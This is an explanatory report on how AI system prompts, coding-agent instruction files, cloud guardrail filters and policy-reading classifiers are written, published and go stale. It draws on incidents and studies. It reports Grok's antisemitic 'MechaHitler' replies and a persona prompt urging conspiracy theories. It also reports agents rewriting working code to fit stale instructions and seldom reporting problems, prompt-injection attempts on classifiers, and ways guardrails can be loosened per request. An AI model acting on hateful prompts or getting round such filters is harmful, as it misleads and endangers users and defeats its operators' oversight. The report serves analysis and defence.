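After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. IT-Online quotes the company's statement that the public would be able to comment on "every prompt change". xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how, and it did not specify the new checks, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

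On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI searched for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the prompt to see how the answers changed. In an account that Willison reproduces, xAI blamed three lines. One read, "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two instructed Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. These two might seem harmless to a reviewer who reads them separately, but in a conversation full of hate speech they encouraged Grok to produce more of it. xAI found that they could override Grok's core values.

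The wording of the three lines does not fully explain the replies. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small change to the prompt can't push other companies' models into racism. Willison added that even if the lines triggered the replies, the fact that they could suggests xAI took a looser approach to safety than other laboratories. In that case, the weakness would have remained in the model after the lines were deleted.

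The July incident also showed that xAI had not kept its promise to publish every change, because the line about offending people did not appear in the public history of Grok's prompts. Relying on the published prompt before xAI gave its account, Willison wrongly suspected a different line, which allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

xAI did better for a while afterwards. Grok 4 had been searching for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before giving its own. When users asked for its surname, it had also picked up the "MechaHitler" joke from the web. On 15 July xAI changed the prompts to stop both behaviours and published the changes. Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use, because the manual process clearly wasn't working.

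In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* still credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts. But in May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks xAI's public collection of prompts, showed that the collection had not changed in six months. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that outsiders have extracted, includes prompts for a later model, Grok 4.2. xAI therefore only partly kept its promise to publish its prompts, and only for a limited time.

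Outsiders can't properly check xAI's other two promises, on review and monitoring. Any review xAI had in place by July did not keep the three harmful lines out of use. The company began investigating on the morning of 8 July, but this doesn't show whether its monitoring team or users found the problem.

### What outsiders can inspect

The three companies publish different parts of their prompts:

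| Company | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for each current Claude model in its chat apps, with dated changes | Versions used with web search, descriptions of tools, the Claude Code prompt |
| OpenAI | Codex prompts | ChatGPT prompts |
| xAI | Grok prompts up to about November 2025, and the prompt of its coding agent | The wording blamed in July 2025, until after the incident |

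Anthropic's record is the most useful for following changes over time. The company has published its system prompts since August 2024, and Willison has turned them into a searchable history where anyone can compare two versions. xAI released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, after users found that the agent could upload whole folders of their files to the company. The release included the main system prompt, but Willison noted that xAI published everything at once, with no record of earlier changes.

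OpenAI published the goblin ban because Codex is open source. The Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for ChatGPT in November 2025, so a similar line there could have remained unknown unless somebody extracted it. Nobody outside the company can confirm that an extracted prompt is complete. 404 Media found prompts for several Grok personalities exposed on Grok's website, including one that instructed Grok to convince users of conspiracy theories.

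A rule that disappears from Anthropic's published prompts may still be in use. The Fable 5 prompt included rules for when Claude could end an abusive conversation, and the published Fable 5.1 prompt omits them. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about them, it described detailed rules for ending conversations and attributed them to a separate block of text that Anthropic adds when the feature is on. A model's description of its own prompt can be wrong, but Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that many chats use versions the company doesn't publish. The passage about not encouraging people to rely on Claude could also have moved to another block, so its absence doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the policy.

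Regulators may see more than the public does. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. A regulator could then read the prompt that was in use when the company wrote the report, but a hot fix can change that prompt the next day. To investigate an incident like Grok's, a regulator would also need the dated history of changes and the name of the person who approved each one.

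## Instruction files for coding agents

Outsiders can rarely find out who changed a company's system prompt or when, but in public software projects they can see every change to an instruction file. Developers keep a project's files and their full history in a repository. Each recorded change, called a commit, has an author and a date, so researchers can follow a single sentence from the day someone added it to the day someone deleted it. Wikipedia's filters have similar histories, but there are far fewer filters than instruction files, and many are hidden.

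*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found agent instructions in about a quarter of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. A line in an instruction file may be a command for running the project's tests, a description of where some code is, or a prohibition. In *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues studied 2,303 files and classified their contents. Of the files they classified, 75.9% contained test procedures and 68.1% described the software's architecture, but only 14.8% contained security instructions. An invented example is "Never write customers' addresses to the log."

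Safety instructions are somewhat more common where agents work unattended. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examined files that start an agent on a schedule or when something happens in the repository. A quarter of the labelled files had safety instructions. Only 9.4% had any defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a web page or file to redirect the agent.

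Many rules are written in response to a mistake. In the repository for Microsoft's .NET software, one agent tries to repair failing tests and another reviews the results and proposes new instructions. After an attempt to change a cryptography test was rejected, the second agent proposed a rule that sends such cases to the people responsible for that code, and the project adopted it. People who read only the rule won't know about the rejected attempt. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* reports that 74.0% of instructions give no reason and that only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of their instructions.

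### Growth and wholesale rewrites

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is the most detailed study of how these rules age. Chakrabarti split every version of each file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next to get 247,694 instruction lifetimes in 1,867 repositories. On average, a file more than triples its number of instructions over its life.

Some files that grew enormously account for much of this average. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%. But 64.3% of repositories still gained instructions, while 26.6% lost them. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and one file in ten had 131 or more.

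Developers seldom delete instructions one at a time. Wholesale rewrites accounted for 67.2% of the instructions removed. Chakrabarti defines these rewrites as commits that remove at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. A typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Anthropic's cut of over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt would probably count as a rewrite.

Rewrites shorten a file but don't stop it from growing again. In the 52 files that Chakrabarti could follow for ten commits on either side of a rewrite, the number of instructions rose by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and by 4.8% after it. Rewrites also seem to remove rules that people still need. Of the instructions that developers added back to a file, 60% had been removed by a rewrite. Commit messages suggest that developers rewrote files because of their length. About 5% of the messages for rewrites mentioned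 that the file was too long, and none mentioned that it had stopped working.

### Why old instructions stay

Chakrabarti found that the longer an instruction has been in a file, the less likely anyone is to delete it at the next commit. The opposite should be true if people deleted instructions mainly because they had gone out of date.

He attributes this to people forgetting why they added it. Suppose a file contains both "Run the formatter before each commit" and "Never commit unformatted code". Deleting either line changes nothing, because the other still works, but deleting both brings back unformatted commits. A developer would have to test every combination of instructions to be certain which are unnecessary, and a file with 39 instructions has about 550 billion combinations. Someone who remembers why a line is there only has to check whether the reason still applies.

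Chakrabarti puts this into a formula for the chance that someone deletes an instruction at a given commit:

Chance of deletion = 0.072 × e^(−0.222a)

Here a is the number of commits to the file since the instruction was added. The first number is the estimated chance that an instruction is unnecessary. The second factor is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason for it, which halves every 3.1 commits. The formula gives these results:

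| Commits since the instruction was added | Chance of deletion at that commit | Share of instructions still in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 74.8% |
| No limit | Approaches 0 | 74.5% |

The chance of deletion falls so quickly that about three-quarters of instructions are never deleted. If a team adds two instructions with every commit, it will have written 200 after 100 commits, and about 151 will still be in the file. From then on, the file will grow by about 1.5 instructions per commit for as long as the team keeps adding them at that rate. If the chance of deletion stayed at 5.8% per commit, the file would level off at about 35 instructions, because the team would then delete as many as it adds, on average.

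The 74.5% covers only deletion in ordinary edits. Rewrites remove about twice as many instructions, so real files are shorter than the formula implies.

Chakrabarti inferred forgetting from the falling rate of deletion and didn't observe it directly. The rate could have fallen for another reason, such as developers deleting the bad instructions early and leaving mostly good ones. He tested a version of this explanation, and it fitted the data much worse. He also found that people delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people do, which makes sense if authors remember their reasons for longer. But authors may also feel freer to delete their own text.

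### Recording the reason

If old rules stay in place because people forget the reasons for them, writing the reasons down should help. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* describes a rule, recorded with its history, that requires developers to add each new internal web client to a security allow list. The record includes the reason (the program otherwise fails a security check when it runs), the date (28 February 2026) and the source (a reviewer's comment about a missing entry). If the project later drops that security check, anyone who reads the record can see that the rule is no longer needed.

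Chakrabarti tested the effect of recording reasons for instructions. Each writing task in the experiment had two or three requirements that a program could check, such as avoiding commas. One copy of a language model maintained a prompt for another copy, which did the writing. The maintainer could not see the requirements. After each round it received a vague complaint, for example that the punctuation broke a rule, and could then add or delete instructions. A fresh copy with no memory of earlier rounds took over as maintainer each time. In one version of the experiment, each maintainer could read notes that earlier maintainers had attached to the instructions, but the writer never saw the notes.

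These were the results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks:

| Notes available to the maintainer | Average number of instructions | Excess over the benchmark's own instructions | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic notes | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Reasons for each instruction | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Recorded reasons kept the prompts short but did not make the results better or worse. The copy that did the writing met about 86% of the requirements when it received the benchmark's own instructions. The maintainers with notes ended up with about the right number of instructions, but often the wrong ones.

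The form of the notes also mattered. Each note had to record the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, and a result that would prove the guess wrong. When Chakrabarti let the maintainer write free-form notes instead, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. A developer who writes only "added after the March problem" may therefore not have recorded enough.

The tasks were also much simpler than work on a real project. Their requirements never changed, and the maintainer got feedback in every round. In a real repository the code changes constantly, and a rule may matter only once a year.

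Chakrabarti also ran a small trial on instruction files from 11 real repositories. One model reconstructed the reasons for each instruction from the project's history, and another removed whatever it judged unnecessary. The second model deleted 17.1% of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6.0% when it didn't. Agents then followed 44.2% of the relevant instructions with the files pruned using reasons, 37.6% with the files pruned without them, and 42.1% with the original files. Pruning with reasons therefore improved on the original files by only about two percentage points.

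He warns that automated deletion will remove some instructions whose reasons still hold. He recommends that a person approve deletions and that safety instructions be exempt. Safety instructions are especially hard to judge by results, because the accidents they prevent may be rare.

### How much of the text is out of date

Only some old instructions are stale. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched instruction files for references to functions, files and other pieces of code that had existed when developers first committed the instructions but had since disappeared. They found at least one such reference in 23.0% of 356 repositories. One file still named a function, "runDAGs", that was no longer in the code.

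That figure makes the problem look larger than it is within any one file. Treude and Baltes checked 18,048 references and flagged 230 (1.27%) as outdated, with a median of one per affected repository. When one of them inspected 50 of the flagged references, 32 were genuine errors. The method also misses references that developers added after the first version. They treat the 23.0% as evidence that existing tools can find such errors, not as a precise estimate of how common the errors are.

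A larger study found that developers maintain some parts of these files fairly well. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of folders and files in 3,346 projects and estimated that only 2.2% were wrong. Developers had fixed 61% of the mentions that went stale, most of them in the same commit that moved the code. Mentions they didn't fix in that commit tended to stay wrong for months.

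Rules were less accurate than descriptions. Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Existing code broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and most of the offending code was older than the instruction file. One project banned the package "encoding/json" from its business code, which still imported it 107 times. Another banned the design library MUI and explained that the team was "actively removing it". These rules described the code the team wanted and hadn't gone stale, but most of the files didn't make clear that the rules were goals.

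A project's instruction files can also disagree with each other. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same subject in different files of the same repository, and 16.1% of the pairs gave different guidance. In Dawarich, an application that records where its users have been, AGENTS.md told agents to check the formatting of JavaScript code with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md required a different program, Biome. Two agents could therefore format the same code differently.

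### Why agents follow outdated instructions

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when their instructions contradict the code. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require the program to report messages with the "print" command, even though the team had since moved to a logging system. Xu and Wu then asked two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, to add a feature to each project.

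The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. They followed the file even when they had noticed that it conflicted with the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies, and Codex CLI in only 2 of 80. One of Claude Code's replies described the existing code as going against the instruction file. In 20 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

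Xu and Wu trace this to how the two kinds of text reach the model. The agent software delivers the instruction file as an instruction, and Claude Code adds a statement that its contents "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, because otherwise anyone could take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. This protection also gives an outdated line in the instruction file priority over the code that disproves it.

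Their remedy is one sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. It tells the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicts with it, and to list every conflict in its final reply. With this sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, reported the conflicts in every run and never rewrote existing code. Nobody had to find the outdated line first, and the agents' reports could help developers correct it.

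But in all 40 projects the file was wrong and the code was right. The one-sentence remedy could do harm when a rule describes a change the team is still making, as with the ban on MUI. When somebody wrote that rule, the project contained 132 imports that broke it, so an agent told to follow the existing code might add another. The same problem would arise with a security rule if a team banned customers' addresses from its logs before cleaning up the old code. An agent given the remedy would have reason to keep logging them.

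Xu and Wu distinguish descriptions of the code from rules, which could help here. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, so an agent can check whether it is still true. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and the agent should follow it whatever the existing code looks like. Xu and Wu's sentence refers to conventions in the code but doesn't separate descriptions from rules. Developers could limit it to descriptions and state that prohibitions still apply to new code, although nobody has tested that wording.

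A wrong instruction can also be worse than none. In experiments reported in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), agents chose the better of two ways to write code every time when a written standard supported it, a third of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse way.

### Errors that the finished work doesn't show

These experiments used conflicts that researchers had invented. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) instead used three outdated lines from active projects. Each line had been correct until the project moved some files, and each had stayed in the instruction file through at least two later edits. In 732 runs, two Claude models fixed bugs in these projects with the line left unchanged, corrected or removed.

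Whether the agents used the outdated line depended on the task:

| What the outdated line gave | Runs that used the old path |
|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 |
| The steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 |

Agents have to run the tests to check almost any repair, so the first line nearly always applied. The third line described code that none of the tasks required, and it did no harm.

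The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. But the outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents usually passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and because that command succeeded, the system reported success for the whole operation. In 19 of 40 runs, the stronger model, Sonnet 5.5, first checked its repair with a command that tested nothing. It generally recovered after a few more steps, averaging 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the correct one.

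This is a small setback for one task, but it recurs in every later task that needs the line. The maintainers are also unlikely to find out. Of the 133 runs in which an agent used an old path, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned the problem, and no agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The task was to fix a bug, so the agents had no explicit reason to edit the file. As with the successful appeals to Meta over the Colombian cartoon, each case ended well, but the faulty entry stayed in place.

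Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. With the corrected version, no agent used the old path. When the researchers removed the steps for adding a component, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. When they removed the test command, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as with the outdated command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Deleting an outdated line is therefore worse than correcting it if the line contains something the agent needs to know.

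Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that when agent software loads an instruction file, it could check whether every path in the file exists. This would have detected all three lines. It wouldn't detect an outdated convention, because a program can't tell from a missing or unusual pattern whether the instruction file or the code is right.

### Whether the files help at all

The evidence on whether instruction files make agents more successful is mixed. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents real programming tasks with and without such files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and those generated by a language model lowered it slightly, but both differences were small enough to be chance. Both kinds of file increased the cost, the generated ones by 20% or more on average.

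The agents took the files into account. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews, which the makers of coding agents often recommend, didn't help the agents find the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to include only what an agent needs and can't learn from the project's existing documentation.

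Their models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and they measured only whether the finished code passed its tests, so they would have missed any benefit to safety or consistency. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a more favourable experiment by Lulla and colleagues, in which instruction files reduced both the agent's running time and the amount of text it produced. The two experiments used different agents and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other.

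A long file isn't necessarily a problem. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a simple rule to begin every new function with a certain comment. He varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule around and, in some sessions, added a second file that contradicted it. None of these changes had a detectable effect on how often the agent followed the rule. The agent did follow it less often as a session went on, and the odds fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. Because the rule was simple, the result doesn't show that an agent can obey a hundred demanding rules at once. The rest of the text in the files was accurate, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when some of it is stale.

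The kind of rule may matter more. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which explicit prohibitions were the only rules that individually improved an agent's performance. In the same experiment, randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules people had selected. This casts doubt on how well developers can judge which rules will help, and is a good reason to test a rule before keeping it.

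A prohibition helps only if the agent follows it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) evaluates ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks outside the model. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. The checks suit rules that a program can test, such as a ban on importing a particular library. They are harder to write for "do not refactor unrelated code", which Ghimire and Damian give as an example of the prohibitions that help agents most.

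## Filters that companies write for the language models they deploy

Cloud companies sell ready-made checks that also run outside the model. Two of the largest are Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the guardrails in Microsoft Foundry. A bank that builds a chatbot on a rented model can use either to block certain words and subjects and to set how readily the provider's classifiers stop a message.

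### Words, topics and thresholds

An AWS customer can block up to 10,000 words or short phrases in users' prompts, the model's replies or both, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. The filter looks for exact matches, and AWS suggests it for offensive language and competitors' names. The customer can set each entry to block the message or only report the match.

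A forbidden topic covers a subject however people phrase it. An AWS customer defines the topic in up to 200 characters and can add up to five sample phrases. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that doesn't want its assistant to discuss investment advice, with "Should I invest in gold?" as a sample phrase. AWS tells customers not to put exceptions in a definition, so the bank shouldn't write "investment advice, except questions about our own savings accounts". It needs a definition narrow enough to exclude those questions, and a later reader may not realise which questions the definition's author meant to allow.

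Both services also run classifiers for general kinds of harm. Amazon's filters act on the classifier's confidence that a message belongs to one of six categories, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Microsoft's classifiers grade the severity of hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm in a message. By default they block anything graded medium or high, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. A classifier can be very confident that a message is mildly violent, so a company switching between the services can't simply copy its thresholds.

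Customers can also easily set Microsoft's threshold the wrong way round. "Low" is the strictest setting because it flags content of low severity and above, but in its overview of guardrails Microsoft labels it "Least restrictive" and labels "High", which flags only the worst content, "Most restrictive". In its setup guide, Microsoft advises customers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds and to adjust them downward later. Customers who follow this advice literally will start with the weakest filter. They could catch the mistake by sending a few mildly violent test messages.

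Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch off the main harm filters for models that Azure, its cloud business, sells directly. But a team can loosen the checks on one product by giving it a different guardrail. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on the model it uses, so a strict setting on the model doesn't protect an agent with a looser one. A developer can also override the usual guardrail for a single request to the model by naming another one in that request.

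Some controls in a guardrail may have no effect. Microsoft's check for whether an answer is supported by its source documents doesn't yet work on agents. Customers can still assign a guardrail containing that check to an agent, but the service skips the check. Microsoft also offers its log-only setting for models but not for agents, so new rules are harder to test on agents, where a mistake could trigger an action.

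### What the settings record

Neither service gives a blocked word an expiry date. The table shows what each stores with an entry:

| Setting | Place for a reason | Author on the entry | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS blocked word or forbidden topic | One description for the whole guardrail | No | No |
| Microsoft Foundry blocked word or pattern | One description for the whole list | No | No |
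| Blocked term in Microsoft's separate Content Safety service | Optional description for each term | No | No |

AWS limits a guardrail's description to 200 characters, though the guardrail may contain thousands of words. *GetGuardrail*, AWS's reference for retrieving a guardrail's settings, lists one creation date and one update date for the whole guardrail. Each custom pattern that detects sensitive information has its own description, where a team can explain why it hides account numbers, for example. There is no such field for a banned word, such as a competitor's name.

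Microsoft's two services differ in the same way. In Foundry, each blocklist has a description, but each entry holds only its pattern and whether that pattern is a search expression. The *Content Safety Service*, an older interface, has an optional field for explaining each term, and its limit of 1,024 characters is enough to record the incident behind a rule.

AWS customers can save numbered versions of a guardrail, and AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a test window for comparing them. A description is optional, and the author's name is in a separate activity log called CloudTrail. To find out who banned a word, somebody would have to find the version in which it first appeared and then search the log for changes around that date. The log shows only recent events unless the customer has arranged long-term storage. Azure's filter policies have a field called SystemData, according to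 Pulumi, which makes tools for managing cloud services. The field records who created and last changed a resource, but not why.

Counting what each rule stops takes further work. AWS doesn't log individual guardrail checks in CloudTrail by default, and it charges extra to log them. A company may have one guardrail for the whole organisation and another for a particular chatbot. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* warns that when both check a message, the log lists their findings but doesn't show which guardrail produced each one. Without a separate trace, a team could see that a guardrail had blocked a harmless question but not which list to correct.

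Some newer settings are not stored in the guardrail. In June 2026 Amazon introduced a way to run individual checks at any step of an agent's work, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). The service returns severity and confidence scores, and the customer's own program decides whether to block, retry or log. The customer can therefore set a stricter threshold for sending a payment than for drafting an e-mail. But because the threshold is in the customer's code, its history depends on the records the programmers keep.

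### Classifiers that read a written policy

A written-policy classifier is a language model that reads a company's rules each time it judges a message. Reddit's Rules Hub applies the same idea to community rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download and run. They work as follows:

1. The company writes a policy that defines what is and isn't allowed.
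2. Its software sends the policy and a message to the classifier.
3. The classifier reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a label.
4. The company's software uses the label to block the message, pass it or send it to a person.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once. It counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly to the message. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also reports results on two public datasets, one from OpenAI's own 2022 research and one called ToxicChat, which consists of messages that people sent to a chatbot:

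| Model | Every policy applied correctly | 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

F1 combines precision with recall, which here is the share of violations that the classifier catches:

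F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high.

A model can score below 50% in the first column and still get most of its individual decisions right. If it applied each policy correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all seven of seven policies right for only 48% of messages. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy for a single policy. A company that uses several policies together should still expect many messages to get at least one wrong label.

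These results may also be better than a company would get with its own policy. OpenAI used its internal policies for the first two tests and a short prompt adapted from them for the third. It doesn't say whether the models had seen these policies in training.

*DynaGuard* (2025) describes a model that its developers tested on unfamiliar policies. As policies, they used instructions from IFEval, a benchmark for instruction following. DynaGuard checked answers from a small model, Ministral-8B, and explained any violation it found, after which Ministral tried again. The corrected answers scored 63.8%, and the developers report that no other checking model they tried could handle these policies. However, the score depends on Ministral's ability to fix a mistake as well as DynaGuard's ability to find it. A program can also check whether an answer follows IFEval's instructions, such as a word limit,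 whereas people may disagree about whether a message is harassment.

When a classifier that applies a written policy blocks a message, the company can read the classifier's reasoning to see why. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. An employee investigating a complaint could therefore read a convincing explanation based on a rule the company never wrote.

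The writer of a message may also try to influence the classifier's verdict, for example by including an instruction to label the message safe. In one of OpenAI's tests, a system message instructed the model not to say "access granted" and a user message was written to make it say so. The smaller safeguard model resisted in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the model it was based on. OpenAI considers this less important because users aren't supposed to chat with the classifier directly, though they still write the messages it reads. OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, so the result doesn't show how often such an attack would change a label. A company would have to test its own filter to find out.

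OpenAI recommends these classifiers for subtle problems where a company has few labelled examples and can wait a little longer for a verdict. It found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Reading a policy for every message is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI first uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner should assess. This makes the policy harder to change than it appears. If the company forbids something new, the smaller classifiers may not select it, in which case it is never checked against the new policy.

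Amazon has a stricter method for checking factual answers that translates a written policy into formal logic. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy. In June 2026 AWS added automated help with improving policies, including a process for customers who have written their own tests.

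### An experiment with people who don't program

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared written policies with two other ways of building a filter. They asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted many comments. Each participant first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove" according to their own taste. The researchers then checked that person's filters against these decisions.

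Every participant then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- For the first, they labelled example comments, and a conventional classifier learned from the labels.
- For the second, they wrote rules from words and phrases, including exceptions, and the software suggested similar words.
- For the third, they described unwanted comments in plain English to GPT-4, and could add examples.

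The prompts produced the best filters overall. Their average recall was 23.2 percentage points higher than that of the rules and 20.5 points higher than that of the labelled examples. Their F1 score was 10.5 and 14.1 points higher, respectively. Prompts and rules did not differ significantly in precision.

Prompts had no advantage in accuracy, the share of all 100 comments that a filter classified correctly. Participants wanted to remove 35 comments on average, so the 23-point gain in recall means that prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments. Since accuracy was almost the same, prompts must also have removed roughly eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. Whether this is an improvement depends on the user. One participant would rather lose a few good comments than see bad ones, while another worried about ending up in an echo chamber.

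The prompts were much harder to improve than to write. They reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average and then levelled off. The rules started from a much lower level but kept catching more unwanted comments throughout the 15 minutes. Neither method became more precise with further work. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment and seldom narrowed existing ones, because narrowing took more thought.

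Some participants couldn't work out what to change in their prompts. One participant's prompt removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the participant could only guess why. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the model still let it through. Others had trouble explaining degrees of severity, such as the difference between calling someone a fool and making a seriously harmful attack. Several went back to listing forbidden words inside the prompt, and many added examples of comments the filter had misjudged.

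Participants had no clear favourite among labelling, rules and prompts. They found labelling easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it, rules easiest for a particular event or topic, and prompts easiest for broad preferences they could put into words. Several valued rules because they could see exactly why a comment had disappeared. Prompts required them to read fewer unpleasant comments. They looked at 53 examples on average while building a prompt, compared with 127 for the rules.

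The participants were not professional moderators, and all the comments were in English and about one political subject. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A current one would probably make fewer strange mistakes, but each person would still have to explain what "too aggressive" means to them. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by letting people label a few difficult comments and having a language model propose changes to the prompt.

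### How a filter changes when nobody edits it

As with Rules Hub, a filter's verdicts can shift when its provider changes the checking model. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by training gpt-oss-120b further, much as a provider might make a new version of a model. OpenAI reports that, given the same policies, the new model applied all of them correctly to 46.3% of messages and the old one to 32.5%. The two models must have labeled at least 13.8% of the messages differently. The true figure is probably higher, since the old model may have been right about some messages that the new one got wrong.

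One checking model can outperform another on some policies but not on others. The safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking when they had to apply several of OpenAI's policies at once, but gpt-5-thinking did slightly better on the ToxicChat benchmark. A company that switches to a checking model with a higher average score may end up enforcing its most important policy less reliably.

Customers can choose when to accept some such changes, but not others. In June 2025 AWS introduced a Standard tier with better detection for the same filters and topics. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) says that customers must opt in to processing in other regions to use it, so they can test the new tier before switching. But Amazon also offers a ready-made list of profanities, which it updates continually. A customer's guardrail records only that the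 list is on, not which words it contains. If Amazon added a word that is also a surname, a chatbot could start to reject a user's name, and the saved versions of the guardrail would show no difference.

Replacing the main model can also change what a filter blocks. Suppose the bank's old chatbot answered "What is a bond?" with a definition, while the new model adds a sentence about who might want to buy one. The filter for investment advice could then block the whole answer, even though neither the question nor the filter has changed. The bank might wrongly blame the new model, or switch off the filter when it only needs to narrow the filter's definition of investment advice.

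The filter can also go stale when the users or the business change. If the bank starts to sell a gold fund, its customers will often ask "Should I invest in gold?", and the filter will block them because that question was a sample phrase for a forbidden subject. Microsoft advises its customers to repeat their measurements after they change a guardrail. All three kinds of drift happen without such a change, so its customers also have to repeat the measurements on a schedule and whenever they replace the main model.

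### Approvals that a coding agent remembers

Agent products also add rules by saving a user's answers to permission prompts. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands that could change something, and the user can choose not to be asked again. According to Anthropic's documentation, this approval is permanent within the project for a command, but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits. The saved approvals form an allow list that the user has built one prompt at a time and may never have read as a whole.

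A saved approval can also go stale. Suppose a developer permanently approves "npm run test", which runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests, at a time when the command is harmless. If a colleague later adds a step that empties a database before each test, the agent can run that step without asking, because the approval is tied to the command's name.

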